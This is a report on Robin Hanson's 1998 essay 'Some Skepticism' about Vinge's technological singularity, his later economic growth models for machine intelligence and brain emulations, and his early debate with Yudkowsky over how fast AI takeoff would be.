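# Robin Hanson's 1998 "Some Skepticism" of Vinge's Singularity and His Later Views on AI Takeoff

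## What did Vinge claim, and what did Hanson object to in 1998?

"Some Skepticism" is the American economist Robin Hanson's short 1998 critique of the technological singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress becomes much faster and much harder for humans to understand. Hanson doubted that smarter minds must improve themselves ever faster, and that humans can know nothing about the world such minds would run. He accepted that strange new minds were coming and that they would make the economy grow.

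### Good's explosion and Vinge's dates

The core of Vinge's argument dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

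Vinge began speaking about a singularity in the 1980s and set out his ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. Ten years later he revisited that range and still thought it reasonable.

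Vinge based his dates mostly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. At a 1992 workshop that he cites, most participants estimated that computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain in ten to forty years. Besides AI, he described three other routes to the singularity: large networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the brain, or people and computers might become so closely linked that the users themselves counted as superhuman. He called this last route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than building a mind from scratch.

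Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers would run those simulations faster still, and Vinge expected the next jump to be as large as the one from animals to humans. Because part of the progress would be the creation of still smarter entities, each round would take less time than the one before. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrived.

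A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. Vinge expected a hard takeoff, which lasts hours to months, rather than a soft one, which lasts years to decades.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and the difference matters for Hanson's reply. A "weakly" superhuman mind is human-like but runs faster. The standard example is an upload, a computer emulation of a particular human brain, running faster than the original. "Strong" superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would produce a single human insight.

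### The symposium

In 1998 Hanson was a year past his doctorate in social science at Caltech and midway through a two-year research post at Berkeley, according to *Robin D Hanson*, a profile from George Mason University, which hired him in 1999. His own page there, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, so by 1998 he had spent longer writing software than doing economics.

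Thousands of conversations about the singularity had taken place by then, but Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they ranged so widely that hardly any examined one idea properly. To focus discussion on a single idea, Vinge's, he invited 34 people to comment. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, the main meeting place of a 1990s movement of technological optimists. The movement's magazine, Extropy Online, then published the comments, the replies and a selection of the list posts. An anthology later reprinted eight of the comments, including "Some Skepticism", as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion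 of Vinge's singularity concept*.

### Easy wins first

Hanson began by boiling Vinge down to two claims:

1. The smarter a mind is, the faster it produces minds that are smarter still.
2. Humans can no more understand posthumans, their superhuman successors, than a goldfish can understand a human.

Hanson accepted much of what Vinge claimed. He thought that within a century there would probably be a wider variety of minds, including uploaded humans who run fast and modify themselves. The economy could grow in spurts as uploads made the easiest modifications, and because "human" labour would no longer have to reproduce at a biological pace. He also thought these new possibilities might make the future somewhat harder to foresee.

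Hanson rejected a particular picture behind the first claim. He wrote that some people imagine a lone engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. Being smarter lets it finish mental tasks sooner, so if adding another 1% stays equally hard, each round is quicker than the last and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time.

The weak point is the assumption that successive improvements are "equally hard". A sensible improver makes the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. This is the essay's central argument, and Hanson supported it with several everyday examples. Students get smarter as they learn, and even learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first and the benefit of extra schooling eventually declines. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but the improvement slows along a power law. Average IQ scores rose dramatically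 over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady rate. And for decades computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design problems had also become harder.

Hanson put no numbers on any of this. The worked example below, written for this report, uses numbers to show what the dispute depends on.

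Suppose the engineer's first 1% step takes a year and its working speed rises in proportion to its intelligence. About 70 steps double its intelligence. The table shows how long successive doublings take, depending on how much harder each step is than the one before.

| Each step is harder by | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 years | 25 years | 13 years | done in 101 years |
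| 0.5% | 59 years | 42 years | 30 years | done in 202 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 70 years | 70 years | never done |
| 2% | 100 years | 200 years | 398 years | never done |

In the top row, the steps take 1 year, then 1/1.01 years, then 1/1.01² years and so on, which adds up to exactly 101 years. In the third row, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every step takes a year and growth is exponential at 1% a year. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down.

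The general rule is short. Let I be intelligence, and let the difficulty of the next 1% be proportional to I^b, where b measures how quickly the easy wins run out. The engineer works at a speed proportional to I, so a step takes a time proportional to I^b / I. The growth rate is the inverse of that, I^(1−b). Multiply by I to get the absolute rate of increase:

dI/dt ∝ I^(2−b)

This reaches infinity in finite time only if b is below 1. Growth is exponential at b = 1 and linear at b = 2.

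In the second row, the steps get harder as the easy wins run out, just as Hanson said they would, but intelligence still explodes, taking twice as long. To prevent an explosion, the steps have to get harder at least as fast as the improver gets smarter. In 1998, nobody had measured how these two rates compare for a mind that redesigns itself.

Do Hanson's cases at least suggest a value? Schooling and factory practice are the weakest of them, because neither closes the loop: a student fills a brain that stays the same brain. IQ scores rise in a straight line, but an IQ point marks a position relative to other people and was never a measure of how fast somebody gets work done. Moore's law is the good case, since chip designers really do use today's chips to design tomorrow's. There the doubling time held roughly constant while the tools improved, which looks more like the third row than the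 fourth. Read that way, Hanson's best example supports steady exponential growth. It does not support an early fizzle, and it sits uncomfortably close to the line where explosions begin. (Chip makers also hired more engineers over those decades, which would move it back to the safe side.)

Still, Hanson only needed to show that an intelligence explosion does not follow from the definition of a smart machine, and he did. I. J. Good's claim that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion was therefore too strong.

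### A jump in output is not faster growth

Hanson also considered whether Vinge's claim was about the economy, but he found little in the large literature on economic growth that ties growth rates directly to either intelligence or clock speed. If people or machines suddenly do certain calculations in less time, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once. An economy that grows 3% a year and becomes 20% more productive overnight is then 20% bigger, but it still grows 3% the next year.

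Hanson allowed for one exception. He saw grounds to suspect that a bigger world economy grows faster, and a gain in intelligence is in effect a gain in size. But he argued that this feedback would have been running for millennia, so it gives no reason to expect anything faster than the acceleration already seen in history. For that acceleration, he cited a paper on growth he had published that June.

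The arithmetic of the one-time jump is right, but it assumes that intelligence rises only once, while Good argued that each gain would bring on the next. Whether that can happen is the question about b. This part of the essay therefore adds less than it seems to. If the easy wins do come first, the economic point follows from that, but if the steps stay easy, the jumps come closer and closer together and add up to an explosion.

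### Goldfish

The rest of "Some Skepticism" is about whether humans could understand their successors. Vinge had used the phrase "completely unknowable" in a 1995 interview in *Wired* magazine, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions. In his 1993 paper, he used "opaque wall across the future" to describe what science-fiction writers felt when they tried to extrapolate.

Hanson argued that the sciences of mind and computation support a sharp distinction between narrow and general systems, not a ladder of minds on which no creature can understand those a few rungs above it. A general system can express a wide range of claims and can eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans became general when they acquired language. Goldfish never became general, and they don't understand people because they can't grasp anything abstract. By contrast, some very stupid computer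 programs can understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. Hanson mentioned Cyc, a long-running project to hand-code common-sense knowledge, as a program that needed rather less detail than most.

Hanson argued that humans should be able to understand the general nature of a "zoo of possible minds", many of them more capable than any person. He allowed that the best account of the winning minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that we couldn't develop those concepts ourselves or have them explained to us. As an example, he noted that physicists had learned a lot about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought.

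Hanson had been trying out this argument for some weeks. In July, in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson 1998), he told the Extropians list that the picture of an incomprehensible god implied a terrible failing of the sciences of mind. He was more candid there about the source of his confidence, admitting that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. Although people are slow and forgetful, he thought that enough of them, with enough time, could understand just about anything important.

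Hanson's argument depends on the phrase "enough time". A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow every step of a large computer program, but would die long before finishing. If posthumans change their world weekly and humans need a decade to understand each change, the future is comprehensible in Hanson's sense, but humans would understand it too late to plan for it. His argument works against the claim that the future is unknowable, but much less well against the claim that it is unknowable in time. How much time humans would have depends on the speed of takeoff, which was the other half of the dispute.

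Hanson also objected to Vinge's converse claim that without superhuman minds, progress would stall because systems would become too complex for people to design. He answered that complexity limits individuals but not humanity as a whole, since groups already understand things and run systems that no single member could. He even suggested that the "individuals" of the future might be simpler than humans, in which case a human would be better placed than most of them to understand the society around it.

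Hanson concluded that the future is hidden by a fog of possibilities that thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than by a wall. He thought the idea of a wall was harmful as well as wrong, because smart people used it as an excuse to stop thinking at the singularity, and some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who went further. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

### What Vinge gave up, and what he kept

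In his replies, Vinge reduced his thesis to two sentences. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His thesis did not require anything to become infinite. He was surprised that these critics mostly objected to "unknowable", since most people he talked to objected to the idea of human-level machines.

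Vinge said he had no "killer argument" in reply to Hanson's point about general minds. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He illustrated this view by suggesting that the self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in their head, and that a superhuman might likewise have a fairly ordinary intellect on top and a vast organisation below. From the outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. As for rebuking the fans, he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge was still describing a future that becomes difficult for humans to comprehend.

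In the replies, Vinge tested his claim by asking what analysts would write in 2050 if no singularity had come. He invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" as their explanation. It holds that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would raise that limit by three units, and a millionfold improvement would raise it by six. Under such a law, exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what it can do, and every attempt at a really large system would end in disaster. Vinge admitted that the law was a "bungle" as stated, because he had no measure of what software achieves.

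Vinge described signs that would show whether the singularity was coming. If building big systems remained a matter of deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Law over the singularity. If people with very powerful hardware turned to non-deterministic, biological methods to get the performance they wanted, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He also expected the most effective research organisations to stop running short of scientists and engineers, and people to lose jobs to machines permanently instead of moving to other sectors. These predictions are easier to check than anything in Hanson's essay.

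Vinge also placed his bets. On 16 September, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, ranked the scenarios from most to least likely:

1. a very hard takeoff that grows out of "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small networked processes;
2. no singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
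3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea of humanity and its machines as one planet-wide organism, which he thought would probably arrive very gently.

So his top two bets were nearly opposites. He called betting at all "really foolish", and he hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

### The argument about timing

After Vinge softened "unknowable", Hanson (1998) wrote on 7 September, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". The remaining issue was timing. Most thoughtful people will grant that descendants who keep improving their technology for a billion years may become something we can barely imagine. Vinge expected this to happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within a few decades.

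The only argument Hanson could find for Vinge's claim was an analogy about simulation, which appears in the 1993 paper and again, reworded, in the replies. He took it to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He saw two problems with this if progress means something economists can measure, such as growth in world output. First, progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the processors involved, human brains, stayed the same speed. Second, computers became vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

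This objection is stronger than the one in the essay because it addresses Vinge's own reasoning, whereas the lone engineer was other people's reading of him. Still, neither fact settles much. The long acceleration shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, but not that faster brains wouldn't help. The record of computers counts for more, but the computers of 1998 only did calculations for human researchers, and Vinge was talking about machines that do the thinking themselves. Faster calculation cannot speed up research much while the researcher remains the slow part. Hanson's strongest point, which he put in brackets at the end, was that even if progress does rise with processor speed, someone still has to say how steeply, which Vinge never did.

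Hanson had wanted Vinge on the list to "flesh out and defend his claims", and said he would otherwise settle for a consensus that Vinge had not backed his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky (1998), a young AI theorist, replied in *Re: Singularity* that "Vinge is *busy*" and offered to supply the analysis himself. When Vinge's ranking arrived without an argument for its order, Hanson gave up within the hour, writing "O.K. Uncle" under the same subject line (Hanson, 1998). He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. In Hanson's view, Vinge also had "dramatic opinions" about how soon and how fast this would happen, but they were not part of the concept, and Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

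That criticism is a little unfair, since Vinge had published a range of years and would stand by it five years later. But Hanson's objection about speed holds, because Vinge's only published argument that superhuman minds would remake the world in months or days was a comparison with animals.

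## What kind of economic explosion did Hanson himself predict?

Hanson had better arguments for explosive growth than Vinge did, and he published one of them three months before the symposium. Over the next two years he went from asking what an explosion would require to forecasting one, with doubling times measured in weeks. His explosion needs machines that can do human work and that factories can make quickly, but unlike Vinge's, it doesn't need them to be smarter than people.

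### The capital model of June 1998

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the economy grow as fast as computers were improving, which meant doubling about every two years. He answered with supply and demand. The good in question is capital, which for an economist covers anything that helps make products people want, including a musician's skills. Technology offers a queue of investment projects, from the best to the worst, and these projects demand capital. People supply it if the return makes waiting worth their while. Three equations link the main quantities:

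r = p + a·g

r = i·A

g + n = s·A

Here r is the market rate of return, p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and a measures aversion to risk, which Hanson set at 1. People who expect to be richer in the future want a higher return before they postpone spending. With g at 2% in 1995, r comes to 5%.

A project's total return is A, but the investor keeps only a fraction i of it, because other people copy the new technology or benefit in other ways. Hanson set i at 50%, "somewhat arbitrarily", which makes A 10%. Total growth was 3.4%, the sum of 2% growth per person and population growth n, then 1.4%. Total growth also equals A times s, the share of the world's capital used to make more capital, so s was 34%.

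Combining the equations gives A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s). With Hanson's values, the bottom of that fraction is 50% minus s, so returns and growth shoot up as s approaches 50%:

| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Total return (A) | Total growth (g + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

In Hanson's slow mode, human impatience holds returns down, and better technology mostly raises s. In his fast mode, s has nearly reached its limit, and better technology raises returns and growth instead.

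Hanson argued that one invention, however good, can't push the economy into the fast mode, because investors compete to start projects first. Suppose a new kind of car will be a superb investment in ten years. Nobody can reserve the project until then, so somebody starts as soon as it promises an ordinary return, and the extra profit from waiting is lost. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to improve the worst project that investors still fund, which means it has to help almost everywhere.

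Bottlenecks make that harder, because most production needs land, energy, skilled people, machines, permits and much else, and if one becomes cheap, the others still limit output. Hanson wrote that even almost free electricity generation would have only a minor short-term effect, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He thought no single technology was likely to bring about the fast mode quickly, though all new technologies together might do so slowly.

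Hanson estimated when the fast mode would begin from the ratio s/i, which he put at 13% for 1750, 34% for 1825, 50% for 1905 and 68% for 1995. If this linear trend continues, the ratio will near 100% around 2150, and the fast mode will begin then.

This forecast is weak. The 1750 figure comes from two countries. Worse, the equations make s/i equal to total growth divided by the rate of return (3.4% over 5% in 1995). As long as population grows more slowly than p, that ratio can reach 100% only if growth becomes infinite, so extending the line to 100% assumes the explosion. Hanson himself called it "possible, though not obvious".

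In the more useful part of the paper, Hanson challenged people who expected rapid growth soon from some special technology to explain, in standard economic terms, how that technology would raise returns almost everywhere, and by October he had his own answer.

### Growth modes

Hanson dated the capital paper 30 March. On 5 June, he told the Extropians list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might change within about 50 years to a growth mode with a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson, 1998).

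Hanson set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised until October 2000. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated gross world product back to one million BC, and Hanson extended the series to two million BC. He then fitted it with a few exponential curves. Each curve grows at its own constant rate, and the fastest starts so small that it makes no visible difference for a long time. Once it overtakes the others, the whole economy speeds up to its rate.

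In the version he preferred, neighbouring modes could also blend, so that a changeover could be sudden or gradual. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and that changeover came out sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, so theirs came out slow. The May 2000 revision gives these figures, next to the rounded ones Hanson later used:

| Growth mode | Becomes the largest part | Fitted doubling time | Rounded |
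|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 1,000 years |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The industry row looks odd because the fit places the world economy of 2000 in the middle of a slow transition. The economy as a whole was doubling about every 15 years, and in the fit that time eventually falls to 6.3 years.

The rounded doubling time fell by a factor of 250 from hunting to farming and by a factor of about 67 from farming to industry. If the next drop is in that range, the industrial doubling time of 15 years (about 780 weeks) would shrink to between 3 and 12 weeks.

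Hanson's own figures are shorter. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, he calculated a new one of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote "a week to a month". But the 60- to 250-fold speedup he gave there, from a doubling time of 15 years, would mean three weeks to three months. The slower range is easier to defend because it starts from measured growth. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), commenting on the paper, doubted that industry could sustain a doubling every 6.3 years, because the American stock market had taken closer to 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century.

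Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each earlier one. It doubled about nine times under hunting and seven under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so the next mode looked overdue. He also counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which lasted 16 doublings. The same number under industry would put the next transition around 2075. He had reason to trust his estimates of speed more than his dates, because when he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, industry's doubling time hardly changed, but the year in which industry became dominant shifted from 2020 to 2060.

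In the 2008 article, Hanson estimated that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

On 27 September 1998, a week after the symposium's open discussion ended, Hanson told the list that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its proponents hadn't explained it or argued for it coherently. He called the trendline "the strongest case I've heard for something like a 'singularity'" and gave it "substantial credence", but warned that it left a lot of uncertainty. On 22 March 2000, Hanson (2000) announced a revision under the subject line "Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?" and wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" (his quotation marks) in the next century, by which he meant explosive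 growth rather than Vinge's smarter minds. Three weeks later he called it "a fantastic and radical prediction".

Between June 1998 and the spring of 2000, Hanson moved the likely date of the explosion from about 2150 to some time before 2100, and he added a speed, with the economy doubling every few weeks. His evidence also changed from a capital model, which has a mechanism but only four data points, to a series of growth modes that covers two million years but comes with no account of what causes a new mode.

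### Thin data and a smoother rival

Nobody knows what the world produced in 500,000 BC. De Long estimated ancient output from population, so for most of the series "world product" mainly reflects the number of people. The hunting mode depends on very few of these estimates. In the draft Finney read in March 2000, the preferred model needed two separate prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1.4 million and 130,000 years. Hanson then replaced three old population figures with two newer ones, and hunting became a single mode with a doubling time of 224,000 years. One of the two ratios behind the forecast therefore depends on a couple of guesses about how many early humans there were.

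Hanson has acknowledged the weaknesses of his data and model. In the March draft he called his data questionable and his model "vastly oversimplified". In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he conceded that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor", but he maintained that both the past and the future could test the model. In the 2008 article, he defended his general approach by arguing that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we can see.

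The other main objection is that growth never came in separate modes and simply got faster as the economy got bigger. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, argued that population and output had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on a path that reaches infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson had tried the simplest curve of this kind, and it fitted much worse than his modes, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%. But each of his fits has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his should fit better.

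David Roodman, who wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory* for Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson as the first to look at output rather than population over such a span. He discussed the rivalry in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*. Roodman assumed that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, and estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. If B is above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time. This is the lone engineer's equation with B in place of 1 − b, so Roodman's estimate corresponds to a b of about 0.45, well inside the explosive range. Unlike the lone engineer, though, the world economy had a growing number of workers for most of that period.

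Roodman's test did not settle the matter in his favour. When he fitted the smooth curve to data up to 1700, it implied only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that actually seen in 1820, and he granted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He also complained that Hanson, like almost everyone else in the field, never specified a statistical model that the data could reject.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against steady growth under farming. Output grew about fivefold between AD 0 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, too large an increase to miss even in data this poor. Hanson's fit is less vulnerable to this objection because in it farming doesn't overtake hunting until about 4900 BC. Garfinkel replied that his own regression up to 1700 could not rule out steady growth, and that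 the data were too bad for the result to matter much.

I don't think anyone can tell from this record which side is right, but both sides' curves lead to explosive growth if they continue. The curves differ mainly in how much warning people would get.

 

### Machines that replace workers

In his post of 27 September, Hanson had also guessed that uploads or AIs might cause the next mode, because the economy would no longer be limited by how fast the labour force can grow. He thought it might be worth putting this idea into a standard growth model, and three days later he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) that he had done so.

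In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes an economy of many jobs that complement each other, so doing one job better makes the others more valuable. As long as computers do some jobs and people do the rest, cheaper computers make human work worth more. Within a single job, though, a computer can replace the person. Hanson ranks the jobs by how large the human advantage is, and as computers get cheaper, they take over the jobs one by one.

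At first, wages rise with output per person. They start to fall once machines that can do the remaining work are worth building. From then on, no employer pays a human more than it costs to rent a machine for the same job. That cost falls with the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. Wages could fall below what a human needs to live on, but people who own a steady share of the world's capital would still get richer.

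In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate is

(T + α·H + γ·C) / (1 − β − γ)

General technology improves at T = 1% a year, the human population grows at H = 1.5%, and computer prices fall at C = 35%, halving every two years. The weights are α = 0.25 for labour, β = 0.5 for ordinary capital and γ = 0.02 for computers. Before machine intelligence, the fraction's numerator is about 2.1% and its denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

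When machines can do all the work, labour's 0.25 share shifts to computers. The numerator rises to about 10.4%, because a quarter of the economy now depends on computers that improve by 35% a year instead of a population that grows by 1.5%. The denominator drops to 0.23, because the economy can now use its own output to make more workers. Growth rises to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months.

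Hanson also varied the model's assumptions. If customers insist on human service in jobs worth 5% of output, the doubling time is 27 months and wages keep rising. If technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, the model becomes extremely sensitive to labour's weight. Moving that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates endlessly instead of settling at a steady rate. Hanson set that version aside to keep his estimates conservative, which was wise, since a model that sensitive can't give a usable number.

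The paper also meets the challenge he had set in June. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, as he pointed out in the 2008 article, while manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. Cheap labour would therefore help almost every project, unlike cheap electricity or cheap factories. But he assumed that the machines exist, and that they appear instantly, never wear out and keep getting cheaper at the same pace, so the 45% shows what would follow from such machines and is no evidence that they are coming. For timing he relied on the growth modes, which at that point gave a median forecast of a one- to two-year doubling time from around 2025.

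### Ems

Hanson had already described such workers in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which argued that people might learn to copy a brain before they learned to design a mind. A programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding how the software works, as long as the new machine handles the basic instructions correctly. Likewise, engineers who could model individual brain cells and scan how one person's cells connect could run that person's mind while knowing little about how it thinks. Vinge was among those who commented on drafts of the paper.

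The economic effects follow from the ability to copy uploads. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money for its computer and body. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so she agrees if lawyers' wages cover the loan and a life she thinks worth living. She keeps agreeing to more copies until wages no longer cover both. A few such people are enough to push all contract lawyers' wages down to the lowest that any of them will accept, and many of the lawyers still working are copies of one woman. Total wealth still rises, so Hanson suggested that people diversify their investments and that governments tax uploads rather than ban them.

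The essay gives no growth rate, but Hanson (2016) does in *The Age of Em*, which describes a world run by ems, his later name for uploads. He expected ems within roughly a century. The economy would double every few weeks, and a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. Almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. The era would last a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em would experience each month as about 83 years.

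The em economy grows quickly because factories can make workers as fast as they make everything else. Hanson lists the idea that speed drives this growth among his "growth myths", which fits his 1998 view that faster thinking gives a one-time jump in output. Today a company can double its machines in a few months, but people take twenty years to raise and train, and extra machines add less and less without people to run them. When a factory can build a computer and load a trained worker onto it, labour and machines grow together, and the main limit is how long factories take to make more factories. Hanson based his estimate of a few weeks partly on that time and partly on the growth modes.

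### Would ordinary AI come first?

Hanson doubted that ordinary AI, designed or trained rather than copied from a brain, would arrive before ems, and he explained why in a talk about the book. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come towards human-level abilities in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he said of recent breakthroughs that he remembered earlier demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive in their day.

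This is weak support for the central premise of a book. Researchers' impressions of what percentage of an unknown distance they have covered are a poor measure of progress, and a straight-line projection assumes that the sudden progress the critics expected will not happen.

Hanson wrote the blog post mainly to answer a different complaint, that ems would invent ordinary AI within hours and so end their own era. The critics imagined a million top researchers, each running a million times faster than a human. In that scenario, progress would be a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

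Hanson replied that more researchers bring diminishing returns, and that where people have measured it, progress looks closer to the square root of their number. That doesn't answer the critics, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of progress would still take about eight hours, as they said.

Hanson's argument about cost is much better. An em that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the imagined team would need as many resources as a trillion ordinary ems. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for that, and by then much of the em era would have passed. Hanson also argued that fast researchers would speed up most other fields too, so AI would not advance far ahead of the rest of the economy. If ems arrived when research was halfway to ordinary AI, he estimated that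 about ten doublings would remain, which would take ten calendar months but feel like at least ten centuries to the ems.

If ordinary AI comes before brain emulations, most of *The Age of Em* describes a world that will never exist. The growth forecast does not depend on which comes first, because the 1998 model works the same way for any machine that can replace a worker and be copied in a factory.

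## How did his dispute with Yudkowsky develop after 1998?

After 1998, Hanson argued about the singularity mostly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had offered to supply the analysis missing from Vinge's argument. Both men came to expect explosive growth, but they disagreed about whether one AI project could grow that fast by itself and leave the rest of the world behind.

### A design for a seed AI

On 7 September 1998, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished design for a "seed AI", a program that repeatedly improves its own design. He expected it to pass a threshold he called the Transcend Point, beyond which each gain in intelligence would let the AI improve its own code enough to produce another gain at least as large.

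This works like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose one unit of extra intelligence lets the AI find improvements worth k more units, which lead to k² more, and so on. The AI ends up two units ahead if k stays at 0.5 and ten units ahead if k stays at 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the AI's intelligence grows without limit.

Hanson replied the next day with three lessons from the long history of humans improving themselves. He argued that easy wins come first, as he had argued against Vinge. His second lesson was that growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together. His third was that big, easy wins are very rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements. In terms of the chain reaction, he expected k to fall, and he asked why an isolated AI should find "a very long stream" of easy wins.

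Yudkowsky refused to reason by analogy. He said he had designed the thing and was explaining how he thought it would work. He expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" because AI research had produced a few big wins, such as neural nets, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson pointed out that this comparison with past AI research was also an analogy.

Hanson also proposed a test of whether half a dozen insights explained most progress in AI. If they did, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was clearly false and concluded that the small insights must matter. The test is unsound, because Newton's laws also fit on a page and reading them doesn't make anyone an engineer.

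Hanson's other example was better. Yudkowsky had listed EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's self-improving program of the 1980s, among the big wins. But Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now needed to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. He was collecting them in CYC, the common-sense project Hanson had mentioned in "Some Skepticism". In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that his team had spent a person-century on the project and entered about a million axioms by hand.

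Yudkowsky's best reply was that no mind in nature rewrites itself. Humans were improved by evolution, a separate process, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson answered that cultures change themselves by choosing what to teach the young. This only partly answers the objection, because a culture still depends on brains that it can't redesign.

Hanson added that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates without a sudden jump in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, hadn't grown a hundredfold in a few years. He took this as evidence of faster growth to come, but not of "AI gods in a few weeks".

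### Five years and a Manhattan Project

By 17 September, Yudkowsky seemed to Hanson to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. The next day, Hanson examined an argument from an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, calling it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. The argument, which appears in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), starts with computers as capable as humans that take two years to double computer speeds. Once they run twice as fast, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing power would become infinite after four years.

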